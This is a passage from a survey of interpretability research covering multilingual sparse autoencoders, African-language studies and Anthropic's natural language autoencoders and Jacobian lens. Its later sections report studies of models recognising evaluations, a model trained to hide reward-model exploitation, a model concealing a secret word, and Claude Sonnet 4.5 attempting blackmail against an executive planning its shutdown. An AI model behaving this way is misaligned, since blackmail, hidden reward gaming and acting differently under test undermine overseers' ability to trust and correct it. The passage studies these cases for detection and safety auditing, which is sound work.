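When the researchers then suppressed a language's features, the model became much worse at predicting text in that language but changed little on most other languages. Suppressing single neurons chosen in a similar way had weaker and less selective effects. Amplifying the features could make the model write in the chosen language, but stronger amplification also produced more incoherent text. When used to detect languages, the features did slightly worse than fastText, a small standard classifier that needs no language model, but they let a researcher see which words triggered the decision.

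Some of the labels are doubtful. One "Japanese" feature activated strongly on pieces of Bulgarian words, and a "Turkish" one also activated on verb endings in Romance languages. A feature can therefore pass the frequency test for one language and still represent something that occurs in several.

The 15 languages include Thai, Hindi and Vietnamese, but not Indonesian or any African language. Andrylie and colleagues, a group in Indonesia, chose the eight languages that Meta officially supports in the model, four more that it handles reasonably well, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Their choice of languages therefore depended partly on which model they could download.

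### What an SAE trained on English can miss

If an SAE's training text is mostly English, its dictionary may lack directions that the model uses for other languages.

Suppose an SAE has learned only the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), because the third number is near zero in English activations. It perfectly reconstructs the activation (4, 3, 0) from an English sentence, but it reconstructs the activation (4, 0, 3) from a Yoruba sentence as (4, 0, 0). Both original activations have length 5, but the feature strengths add up to 7 for English and only 4 for Yoruba. A researcher who compared these totals might conclude that the model responds more weakly to Yoruba, but the SAE has lost part of the response.

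*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models settle on an output language, uses a simple measure of this loss:

fidelity = 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖,

where h is the activation and ĥ its reconstruction. In the example, fidelity is 1 for the English sentence and 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 for the Yoruba one. Fidelity limits what any analysis of the features can establish, because changing the features can't affect the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. A group with a downloaded SAE can calculate fidelity for each language in minutes.

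The problem could affect the results of *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (Sin, Huseynov and Zhang, 2025), which used Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia to compare ten languages in Gemma 2 2B. The three researchers, at the National University of Singapore, took the English phrases that activated each feature most strongly, machine-translated them into nine other languages, and measured the features' activations again. On average, activations were up to 26% weaker in Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam than in languages with more training data, such as Spanish and Chinese.

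Sin and colleagues interpret this result as a weakness in how the model processes those languages. They acknowledge that bad translations could also explain it. The SAEs are another plausible cause because they were trained mostly on English text, but the paper doesn't list them among its limitations. Measuring the SAEs' fidelity in each language would have helped separate these explanations.

They also fine-tuned the model to close the gap. Feature strengths for Malayalam rose by 88%, but a large rise was likely because the training rewarded the model for matching the English strengths. Accuracy on a Malayalam version of ARC-Challenge, a science exam, rose by only 1.4 points from 26.3%, and guessing among four answers would get 25%. If weak features were the main reason for the model's poor Malayalam, strengthening them this much should have improved accuracy more.

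### How much multilingual training changes

The most direct test of training SAEs only on English comes from Germany. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia text in 21 languages, using the same SAE design and amount of text for both. They did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers work at Saarland University, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, TU Darmstadt and two other German centres.

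The main test asked the model, in one language, to translate an English sentence, and used steering to make the translation come out in another. The prompt might be in German, for example, and the steering direction might be for Arabic. The table gives average scores for Gemma on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality on which higher is better:

| Layer steered | SAE trained on 21 languages | SAE trained on English | Gemma Scope |
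|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 49.6 |
| 14 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 61.8 |
| 23 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| 32 | 47.4 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| 40 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 13.3 |

Multilingual training helped only slightly on Gemma, although the abstract describes its benefit as consistent. It added 0.4 points at layer 14, the best layer. The group's own English-only SAE beat Gemma Scope there by 11 points, so most of the multilingual SAE's lead over Gemma Scope must have some other cause, such as the use of Wikipedia text or a steering strength that suited some SAEs better than others. Gemma Scope did best at three of the five layers.

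At layer 13 of Llama, multilingual training raised translation quality from 60.4 to 66.3, but the share of outputs in the intended language fell from 62% to 58%. Steering with Llama Scope, the suite from Fudan University, failed almost completely at every layer tested.

These averages may underestimate the problem for the languages with the least data. Most of the 21 languages are European, and Afrikaans is the only one that developed in sub-Saharan Africa. Each SAE was also trained on only about 123 million tokens, which may be too few for its features to stabilize. But the small training set makes the experiment quick to repeat, since each SAE took about three hours on one high-end processor. A group that studies Hausa or Javanese could train a matching pair of SAEs on its own language and English, and measure how much the difference matters for that language.

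Researchers who use ready-made SAEs address the issue to different degrees. Andrylie and colleagues point out that Gemma Scope's training text was mainly English, and suggest that the dominance of English in the training data may explain why English features behaved differently in their steering tests. *LangFIR* (2026) presents a method for finding language features, developed with US public funding and remote access through NDIF. It lists its reliance on ready-made SAEs as a limitation. The available SAEs restricted the tests to three models from two "English-centric model families", and left low-resource languages, which have little training text, as an open question.

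### Active features in Tiny Aya

Training an SAE on many languages removes one explanation for differences between them, but the remaining differences can be hard to interpret. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes a 2026 community project on Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters that Cohere designed for more than 70 languages. Farseen Shaikh, an independent researcher, and two teammates trained an SAE on each of the model's four regional versions. They ran about 1,000 sentences in each of 61 languages through the model and counted the active features per token.

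In the global version, an average Irish token activated about 645 features, a Yoruba token 218, an English token 143, a Hindi token 103 and a Gujarati token 90. Without Irish and Welsh, the two extreme cases, the highest count was still about 2.4 times the lowest. How the model splits words into tokens didn't explain the pattern across languages, although the ranking of languages changed when the team counted features per character.

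A low count is not a reliable sign that the model serves a language badly, since English is also near the low end and Yoruba is well above it. Shaikh declines to draw any conclusion about quality. In a separate test on 30 Thai answers, the Thai features were about as active when the model invented facts as when its answer was good (correlation 0.05, confidence interval −0.31 to 0.41). In one answer, the model wrote in fluent Thai that Ayutthaya, the former royal capital, was an Indian television actress. The sample is too small to rule out a weak relationship, but these features seem to indicate which language the model is writing rather than the quality of its answer.

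The project also shows how a measurement can create a false result about languages. The team first called a feature language-specific if at least 60% of its activity came from one language. Irish had 752 of the 941 features that met this rule, because Irish text activates so many features of every kind. After the team gave each language equal weight, the total fell to 226, of which Irish had 93.

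The text used to train these SAEs did not include Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa or Zulu, although one version of the model is meant for Africa and West Asia. The project therefore can't show whether that version has more features for African languages than the others. Cohere Labs' page lists this as a limitation, along with the use of a single layer and a single seed.

### Two studies from Cape Town

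Two of the clearest examples of interpretability research done in Africa come from the University of Cape Town. Both work directly with activations rather than using SAEs, so the language of an SAE's training text isn't a concern.

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) compares 30 languages in nine open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. For each language, it measures the average cosine similarity between the activations of random pairs of tokens. A high average means that the activations point in similar directions, which may make it harder for the model to tell words apart. The paper also measures how evenly the activations vary across all dimensions.

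In the last layer, languages with less text on the web were more crowded in all nine models. The rank correlation between the amount of text and the crowding was −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B, −0.58 in Qwen3 8B and −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B. But the choice of languages makes the cause hard to identify, because all 17 languages in the three lowest-resource groups are spoken in Africa, while the 13 in the two highest are European languages and Turkish. Including low-resource languages from elsewhere, such as Quechua or Maltese, would help separate the effect of scarce data from other differences between the groups. Amharic didn't fit the pattern, probably because it was the only language not written in the Latin alphabet.

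Meyer and Buys went further than most such studies and tried to fix what they had found. They trained all nine models further on text in each of ten African languages, with and without a penalty for crowding:

loss = prediction error + average cosine similarity between tokens.

The penalty worked as intended on the activations but barely changed the models' abilities. The next table gives average scores on IrokoBench, a set of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics questions that people translated into African languages:

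| Model | Before | Ordinary further training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.0% | 25.2% | 25.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.0% | 36.3% | 36.4% |

In Qwen3 8B, average similarity fell by 0.69, a large drop on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1, yet the score was only a tenth of a point higher than with ordinary training. Gemma 3 12B improved most from ordinary training even though its activations became slightly more crowded. Both results suggest that crowding is mostly a symptom of scarce data and not a major cause of poor performance. Meyer and Buys are more optimistic and emphasise larger gains on some hard tasks, such as a rise from 15.6% to 16.5% in mathematics for Gemma 3 12B, but they also say that most gains were small and inconsistent.

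In *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, Said and Shock (2026) asked whether a model represents African subject matter similarly in different African languages. Both are at the University of Cape Town, and Said is also at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS). They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to translate 1,628 English sentences about African and Western cities, foods, landmarks and languages into nine African languages, plus Danish, Finnish and Quechua for comparison. For each language, they computed an "Africa versus West" direction by subtracting Gemma 4 31B's average activation for the Western sentences from its average for the African ones.

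At one of the earlier layers, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 between pairs of African languages, and 0.35 between an African language and one of the other three. The similarity among African languages extended across language families. But it might come from the translations, because no speaker of the languages checked them and a single system could make similar mistakes in related languages.

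In a second experiment, they made directions for Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa from English sentences and added them while the model wrote in English. Asked for the nickname of "this country's" football team, the model named Nigeria's Super Eagles or Kenya's Harambee Stars, depending on the direction. Across 40 prompts, 68% to 89% of usable answers matched the intended country, compared with 4% to 8% for random directions of the same length.

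The random directions are a good baseline, and many better-funded steering studies lack one. Said and Shock acknowledge that they didn't compare steering with simply naming the country in the prompt. Another weakness is that a Google model was the translator, the judge and the subject of the study. The experiment doesn't show whether steering works when the model writes in Yoruba or Swahili.

### Refusals in Nigerian languages

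*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) found that models that refuse harmful requests in English often comply with the same requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. Faruna is an independent researcher, and the paper appeared at an ICML workshop. The finding fits an earlier study that, according to the benchmark *LSR* (2026), found that safety training reduced harmful answers by about 45% in high-resource languages but only about 20% in low-resource ones.

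Faruna proposes that the refusal mechanism exists but requests in these languages don't trigger it. To test this, Faruna took a direction associated with refusal in English and added it while the model processed the other languages. The model then refused much more often, without any retraining or training data in those languages.

This is good evidence that the models can still refuse in these languages, but weaker evidence that they recognise the requests as harmful, because a strong enough push towards refusal makes a model refuse anything. One model also refused nearly all harmless requests. Another, at the strongest setting, refused half the harmless requests in Hausa but only 6% in Igala, so the method distinguished harmful from harmless requests much better in Igala. For Arabic, steering usually reduced refusals. The abstract in ICML's listing of the paper presents the dormant mechanism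 as a fact, while the full paper's abstract presents it as something the results suggest.

Refusals are also hard to count in these languages. Faruna checked 128 answers by hand, without a second annotator, and found that many apparent refusals from the smaller models were expressions of confusion about the language. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, similarly warns that tests may overestimate safety when a model's writing is so poor that it can be mistaken for a refusal. Such studies need fluent speakers to read the answers, and a group in Lagos or Kano could probably find such speakers more easily than one in California.

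One of Faruna's methods uses a single feature from a ready-made EleutherAI SAE, but the paper doesn't discuss the language of that SAE's training text. The next table shows where each group works and how it dealt with the issue.

| Study | Where the researchers work | Languages | SAEs | English-heavy SAE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrylie and colleagues | Indonesia and the UAE | 15, none Indonesian or African | Ready-made | Mentioned for Gemma Scope |
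| Sin and colleagues | Singapore | 10, including Indonesian and three from India | Ready-made | Not among the stated limitations |
| Al Ghussin and colleagues | Germany | 21 | Own and ready-made | Main subject |
| *Inside Tiny Aya* | Independent lead researcher | 61 | Own, multilingual | Lists six missing African languages |
| Faruna | Independent | Four from Nigeria, Swahili and Arabic | Ready-made | Not discussed |
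| Meyer and Buys | South Africa | 30, of which 17 spoken in Africa | None | Doesn't apply |
| Said and Shock | AIMS and South Africa | Nine African, three others | None | Doesn't apply |

### Computing, travel and mentors

Computing costs don't rule this work out. Said and Shock spent about $1,000 on one rented processor, and Faruna ran the smaller models on a consumer graphics card. But the work still needs funding. Meyer and Buys used Google funding and cloud credits, their university's computing cluster and a grant from South Africa's National Research Foundation. A Google DeepMind scholarship supported Said. Both Cape Town studies also used Google's Gemma models, so the company influences this research through both its funding and its choice of what to release.

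Travel, mentors and places to publish are harder to buy for a single experiment than computing is. The Deep Learning Indaba, a charity run largely by volunteers, tries to provide them through an annual meeting for African AI researchers. According to its *Urunana Impact Report* (2025), 2,974 people applied for the August 2025 meeting in Kigali, and 988 attended in person. The charity gave 390 travel grants, up from 200 the year before, which helped pay for roughly two in five of those attending. It also supported 44 national events with grants averaging $2,000, twice Said and Shock's computing bill.

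The Deep Learning Indaba, a charity, arranged 135 mentoring pairs during the year, but only 20 were for authors preparing papers. It received about 95 papers, trained its reviewers, and published 19 papers in its first full archived proceedings. Attendees who answered a survey said mentoring had helped them find supervisors and choose research directions, but the charity admits that it hasn't yet measured long-term effects systematically. It plans to follow up with attendees after six and twelve months.

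The report's descriptions of workshops, tutorials and papers mention African languages, health, climate, robotics, responsible AI and quantum machine learning, among other subjects, but not interpretability. The Indaba offers much of what a newcomer to interpretability would need, but there is little sign that it has directed people towards the subject. Its donors include Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, and no donor provides more than 15% of its budget.

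### What African language researchers publish

The *7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing* (AfricaNLP 2026), held in Rabat in March, published 30 archival papers. None of their titles mentions a study of what happens inside a model. The closest are a paper on how tokenizers disadvantage some languages and one that uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) to match vocabulary between Bantu languages. Ten papers are about speech, and many of the others present datasets, translation systems or tests.

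These priorities make sense. Bambara and closely related languages have about 40 million speakers in West Africa, but until recently the only open dataset for Bambara speech recognition had 30 hours of recordings. RobotsMali, a laboratory in Bamako, collected another 612 hours and described the work in the proceedings. For most Bambara speakers, a working speech recogniser would be far more useful than an explanation of how an existing model represents their language.

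The count of zero probably understates the interest in interpretability, because a paper can analyse activations without mentioning them in its title, and 14 other papers at the workshop don't appear in the proceedings. One of the five invited talks, by Barbara Plank of LMU Munich, traced how multilingual representations form during training. Francois Meyer, of the Cape Town study, also gave an invited talk at AfricaNLP, but it was about training language models on limited data. Meyer and Buys published their work on model internals seven months later at EMNLP, a large international conference in Budapest.

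## Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens

Said and Shock needed little more than an open model and a rented processor, because others had already done most of the engineering. Anthropic released two new methods in 2026, and outsiders could try both almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English sentences, and the Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Anyone can read their output, which makes the methods easy to use and their results easy to believe.

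### Putting an activation into words and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that starts with three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The activation verbalizer (AV) learns to turn an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor (AR) learns to turn that text back into an activation. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE) but uses English instead of a dictionary of features.

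1. The target model reads some text, and the software records an activation h at one layer, usually in the second half of the model, and rescales it to length 1.
2. The software inserts h into a fixed prompt, in the place of one token. The verbalizer continues the prompt with an explanation, z, of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and predicts the activation.
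4. The squared distance between the prediction and h is the error, and both models learn from it.

In symbols, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is the text that AV writes for h.

Suppose h = (0.6, 0.8) and the verbalizer produces two explanations. From "a rhyme about a rabbit" the reconstructor predicts (0.8, 0.6), a squared error of 0.08. From "a cooking recipe" it predicts (1, 0), a squared error of 0.80. Training can adjust the reconstructor's weights directly to shrink these errors. Because a word can't change by a tiny amount, the verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead, which makes explanations with smaller errors more likely.

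The loss does not reward the verbalizer for writing true or even readable statements. In early experiments, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The team therefore first trains both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalises the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. Training on the summaries alone gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check whether the two models were using a private code, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

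### What NLAs found in Claude

The most convincing case involved early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's explanations described the user as Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected bad training data. They found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not, and this finding doesn't depend on trusting the NLA.

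They also repeated an earlier study of rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The team edited the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. This changed the rhyme about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstructed "mouse" version did not have this effect on this model.

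Safety researchers care most about whether a model recognises a test without mentioning it, since a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, reports signs of this recognition in 16% of runs on a destructive coding test, where the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations. The percentages depend on an arbitrary rule that counts a run if even one of 50 randomly chosen tokens has an explanation that mentions a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons. When they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, as expected.

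In another test, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and to hide that it did so. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent found the underlying motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% using other tools. NLAs trained at a later layer produced explanations that never mentioned reward models, which would have misled anyone relying on them.

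### False claims and high costs

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included a false claim that the text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle whose name does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulation. They found that broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading the explanations for themes and confirming anything important with another method.

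These rules of thumb come from claims about the input text, which a reader can check against the text. Auditors want claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, which can't be checked that way. The verbalizer is also a full language model with its own knowledge. Given an activation that encodes only "vodka", it could add "Russian" from that knowledge, whereas a linear probe is too simple to do so.

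The other main limit is the amount of computation NLAs require. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after the initial training on summaries. Reading one activation means generating about 500 tokens, so reading the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million. The team considers longer transcripts impractical to read in full.

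### The Jacobian lens

On 6 July, Anthropic released a method that needs much less compute, along with a post called *A global workspace in language models* (2026). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

A language model's last step multiplies its final activation by a fixed table of numbers, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the model but poorly in earlier layers, where a different direction may represent the same concept. The Jacobian lens first converts the activation into the form used by the final layer, then applies W_U.

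To build the translation, the software takes an activation at layer ℓ and calculates how fast each number in the final activation would change if each number in the earlier one rose slightly. The table of these rates is a Jacobian. It covers effects at the same token, t, and at every later token, t′. Averaging over tokens and over 1,000 passages gives one table per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all passages and all t′ ≥ t.

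The lens then reads an activation as

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Researchers look at the words with the highest values.

For example, suppose h = (3, 1), and W_U scores "the" by the first number and "spider" by the second. The logit lens ranks "the" above "spider", 3 to 1. If the later layers on average swap the two numbers, then J_ℓ h = (1, 3), and the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first.

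The averaging separates a general tendency to bring up a word from effects specific to a single passage. Unlike SAEs, the lens has no random starting values, so two groups that use the same model and passages get the same result. Lenses built from as few as 10 passages already beat the logit lens, and more passages help only a little.

### Hidden steps and hidden motives

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

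The team also tested whether these directions matter more than others. They built a probe for each hidden step without using the lens, then split each probe into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed 61% of answers, compared with 28% for the remainder.

Other tasks didn't depend on the lens directions. After a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

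The lens also detected the hidden motive in the reward-exploiting model described above. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a normal version of the model. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but it didn't in any of 180 runs. After the team removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it mentioned being tested fell from 71% to 3%.

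Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model's alignment because of its limits. It can show only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it doesn't show how the concepts in a list relate to each other. Some lists make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Practised tasks can bypass the lens directions, so a practised bad habit might bypass them too.

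They also compared the two methods by giving an auditing agent one or the other and asking it to judge 18 claims about six transcripts. The lens did about as well as the NLA on four transcripts and clearly worse on two, scoring 6.0 out of 10 on the language-switching case against the NLA's 9.9. The NLA had an advantage because the correct answers came from the NLA paper.

### What outsiders received, and what they built

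Anthropic released code for training NLAs, along with trained versions for several open models. Neuronpedia hosted two of them, for the chat versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, on a page where users can click a token to read its explanation. By 17 May, ten days after the paper was published, Lin and Chanin were also offering access through code (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The default limit of 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, lets a student get explanations for up to 1,920 tokens an hour without owning a graphics card.

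Lin and Chanin asked users to contribute NLAs for other models, and a community member, Andy Xu, trained one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia called it "surprisingly workable" for simple concepts but couldn't use it to reproduce the more complex results, such as the planned rhyme. The NLA may not be the cause, because a model that small may not plan its rhymes.

Gurnee and colleagues released code and their test prompts for the Jacobian lens, and Neuronpedia again provided a web page. In the week of the launch, Neuronpedia added 10 models to the page and offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. *JLence* rebuilt the method from its description for four small Qwen and Gemma models, using a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory. Its maker apparently did not know that official code existed.

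One group had started even earlier, when Anthropic sent out a draft and requested a public review. The reviewer and two students replicated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 passages. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a coding agent given the paper handled the replication fairly well. The group also built a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight processors.

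They also made a new finding in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. Phrases meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens when the model read ambiguous sentences, such as an isolated line of verse. Suppressing the directions for those phrases made the model worse at working out the context. The reviewer calls the finding preliminary, but it suggests that the concepts a lens can show depend on the model's vocabulary.

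Later papers extended both methods:

- Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied NLAs to the difference between an original model and a version trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word for most of the models. All six work at the University of Southern Denmark.
- *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a way to read phrases that have no single token.
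- *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses lens directions to compare language models with vision and video models.

### Outside tests

The sharpest disagreement with Anthropic's results is over whether NLAs make more false claims as they train. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that unsupported claims increased in NLAs for Qwen, Gemma and the Swiss model Apertus. The difference could come from the models, the training or the way each team counted. Until someone settles it, users have no good reason to assume that training an NLA for longer will make it more truthful.

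Lek and colleagues, based mainly at the Swiss universities of Neuchâtel and Bern, also found that the loss can fail to reward the verbalizer for being specific. Suppose one explanation fits the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single prediction for each explanation is (0, 0), with an error of 1. A vaguer explanation that fits all four activations leads to the same prediction and the same error. Their version, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor model the whole range of activations that fit an explanation instead of predicting just one. It kept the improvements in usefulness while slowing the growth of false claims and bad writing.

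*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text may still describe it wrongly. If the verbalizer wrote "King Jungjong" for every passage about Korean history, the reconstructor could learn to link that phrase to Korean history and rebuild the activation well, even for passages that never mention the king. The argument seems right, and it fits Anthropic's results. On average, deleting true claims from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable to show which individual claims were true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges explanations one claim at a time.

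Better tests of usefulness are starting to appear. Lin and Chanin asked for tests that are hard to game, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces several benchmarks modelled on auditing tasks, though it came from Anthropic's own fellowship programme. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares NLAs with the logit lens and with models trained to answer questions about activations.

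The lens has had fewer critical tests. The reviewer found the evidence for hidden intermediate steps strong but doubted the blackmail result. Removing the direction for "fake" may stop the model from writing the word, and its absence may change the rest of the model's reasoning. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that lens directions in open models persisted across layers, tokens and contexts more than random directions did. But in Qwen3 14B, ordinary principal components matched the lens on one of these measures after the first five directions.

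A comment under the review describes the most useful practical test. The commenter fixed the analysis in advance and used Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen 2.5 7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple analysis of word frequencies, a smaller gap than the commenter had required for success. On control inputs with no hidden hint, the lens scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). The commenter called this chance, but if the score is an AUC, guessing would give 0.5, which is below the whole interval.

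### When the output is easy to read

An NLA explanation such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" seems to need no interpretation, so a lawyer or journalist who reads it may mistake it for a transcript of the model's thoughts. A newcomer is more likely to ask what a TCAV score of 0.73 means, because it looks technical.

Some of that impression comes from the training. The prompt for the initial summaries asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. So the verbalizer was trained on examples of reports about a model's thinking before it was trained on reconstruction errors.

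The wording for the public was also stronger. The paper says that explanations from the blackmail test "suggest" the model was aware of being evaluated, and cautions that nobody can observe its true belief. A caption in Anthropic's general post says that the explanation "reveals its suspicions". The same post warns clearly that explanations can be wrong, and Lin and Chanin put a warning about confabulation near the top of their post. These caveats are much easier to find than the ones for Gemma Scope. But readers may forget a warning at the top of a page as they read the hundreds of fluent sentences below it, and they can't tell from the wording which sentences are false.

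A different risk with lists of words is that people can build stories from them. Twenty-five words at each of 25 layers for a 1,000-token passage make 625,000 entries, and someone looking for "fake" or "threat" will probably find it. Gurnee and colleagues guarded against this in their tests of deliberately misaligned models by counting the same words in a normal model. Casual users of the web page have no such baseline unless they make one. The reviewer advises using the lens to suggest explanations and confirming them by other means.

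The comparison with the brain also attracted attention. A week after the release, *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, joked that according to the headlines Anthropic had found consciousness. Anthropic had sought expert comment before the release. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists known for their work on global workspace theory, described several close similarities to the human workspace. Anthropic revised its own paper partly in response to their questions.

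### From paper to outside use

| Method | Paper | Ready-made version for outsiders | Early outside use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 2017 | Not needed, as users train their own concept vectors | Regression concept vectors for breast tissue, 2018 |
| SAEs on language models | 2023 | Gemma Scope, July 2024 | InterPLM for proteins, November 2024 |
| NLAs | 7 May 2026 | Same day | Xu's small NLA, by July 2026 |
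| Jacobian lens | 6 July 2026 | Same day | Replication on Qwen from an advance draft |

The delay has clearly shrunk, from a year or so to weeks or days, but the table makes the change look larger than it is. The early users of TCAV and SAEs listed here applied the methods to medicine and biology, where they needed suitable data and expert labels. The early users of NLAs and the lens were mostly interpretability researchers trying them on more language models, which is a much smaller step. Outsiders also published SAE work on language models in 2023, at about the same time as Anthropic. None of the 2026 work described here comes from a hospital or a biology laboratory.

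The methods spread quickly partly because Neuronpedia, a shared platform, already had the users and the open models. Coding agents probably helped too, as did the small amount of compute a lens needs, which is a few processor-hours compared with hundreds for an NLA.

Researchers are also publishing criticism of new techniques sooner. Nicolson's tests of concept vectors on synthetic images appeared seven years after TCAV, and Paulo and Belrose compared SAE seeds about 16 months after the first SAE papers on language models. Lek and colleagues published their results on false claims four months after the NLA release. By then Anthropic was already using NLAs in its safety checks on new models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes their use during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, where they helped find cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that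 neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

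## Workshops, conferences and journals

Anthropic published its 2026 methods on its own websites, and other interpretability researchers picked them up within days. Few biologists read those sites. They are more likely to encounter sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a journal such as *Nature Methods*, which published InterPLM, and a researcher whose main venue is AfricaNLP may not encounter them at all. The venue also affects who checks a result. Journal editors send papers to reviewers before publication, whereas readers of a blog post may or may not check it after it appears.

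Research on the insides of language models grew up with both systems, because two groups of people started it separately.

### The older community and the newer one

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) tells the history of the two groups. The older one works in natural language processing (NLP), the academic study of computers and human language. By 2016 its members were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks, and they later used probes and studied single neurons and the geometry of activations. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular workshops at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020, ACL's main conference gave interpretability its own track.

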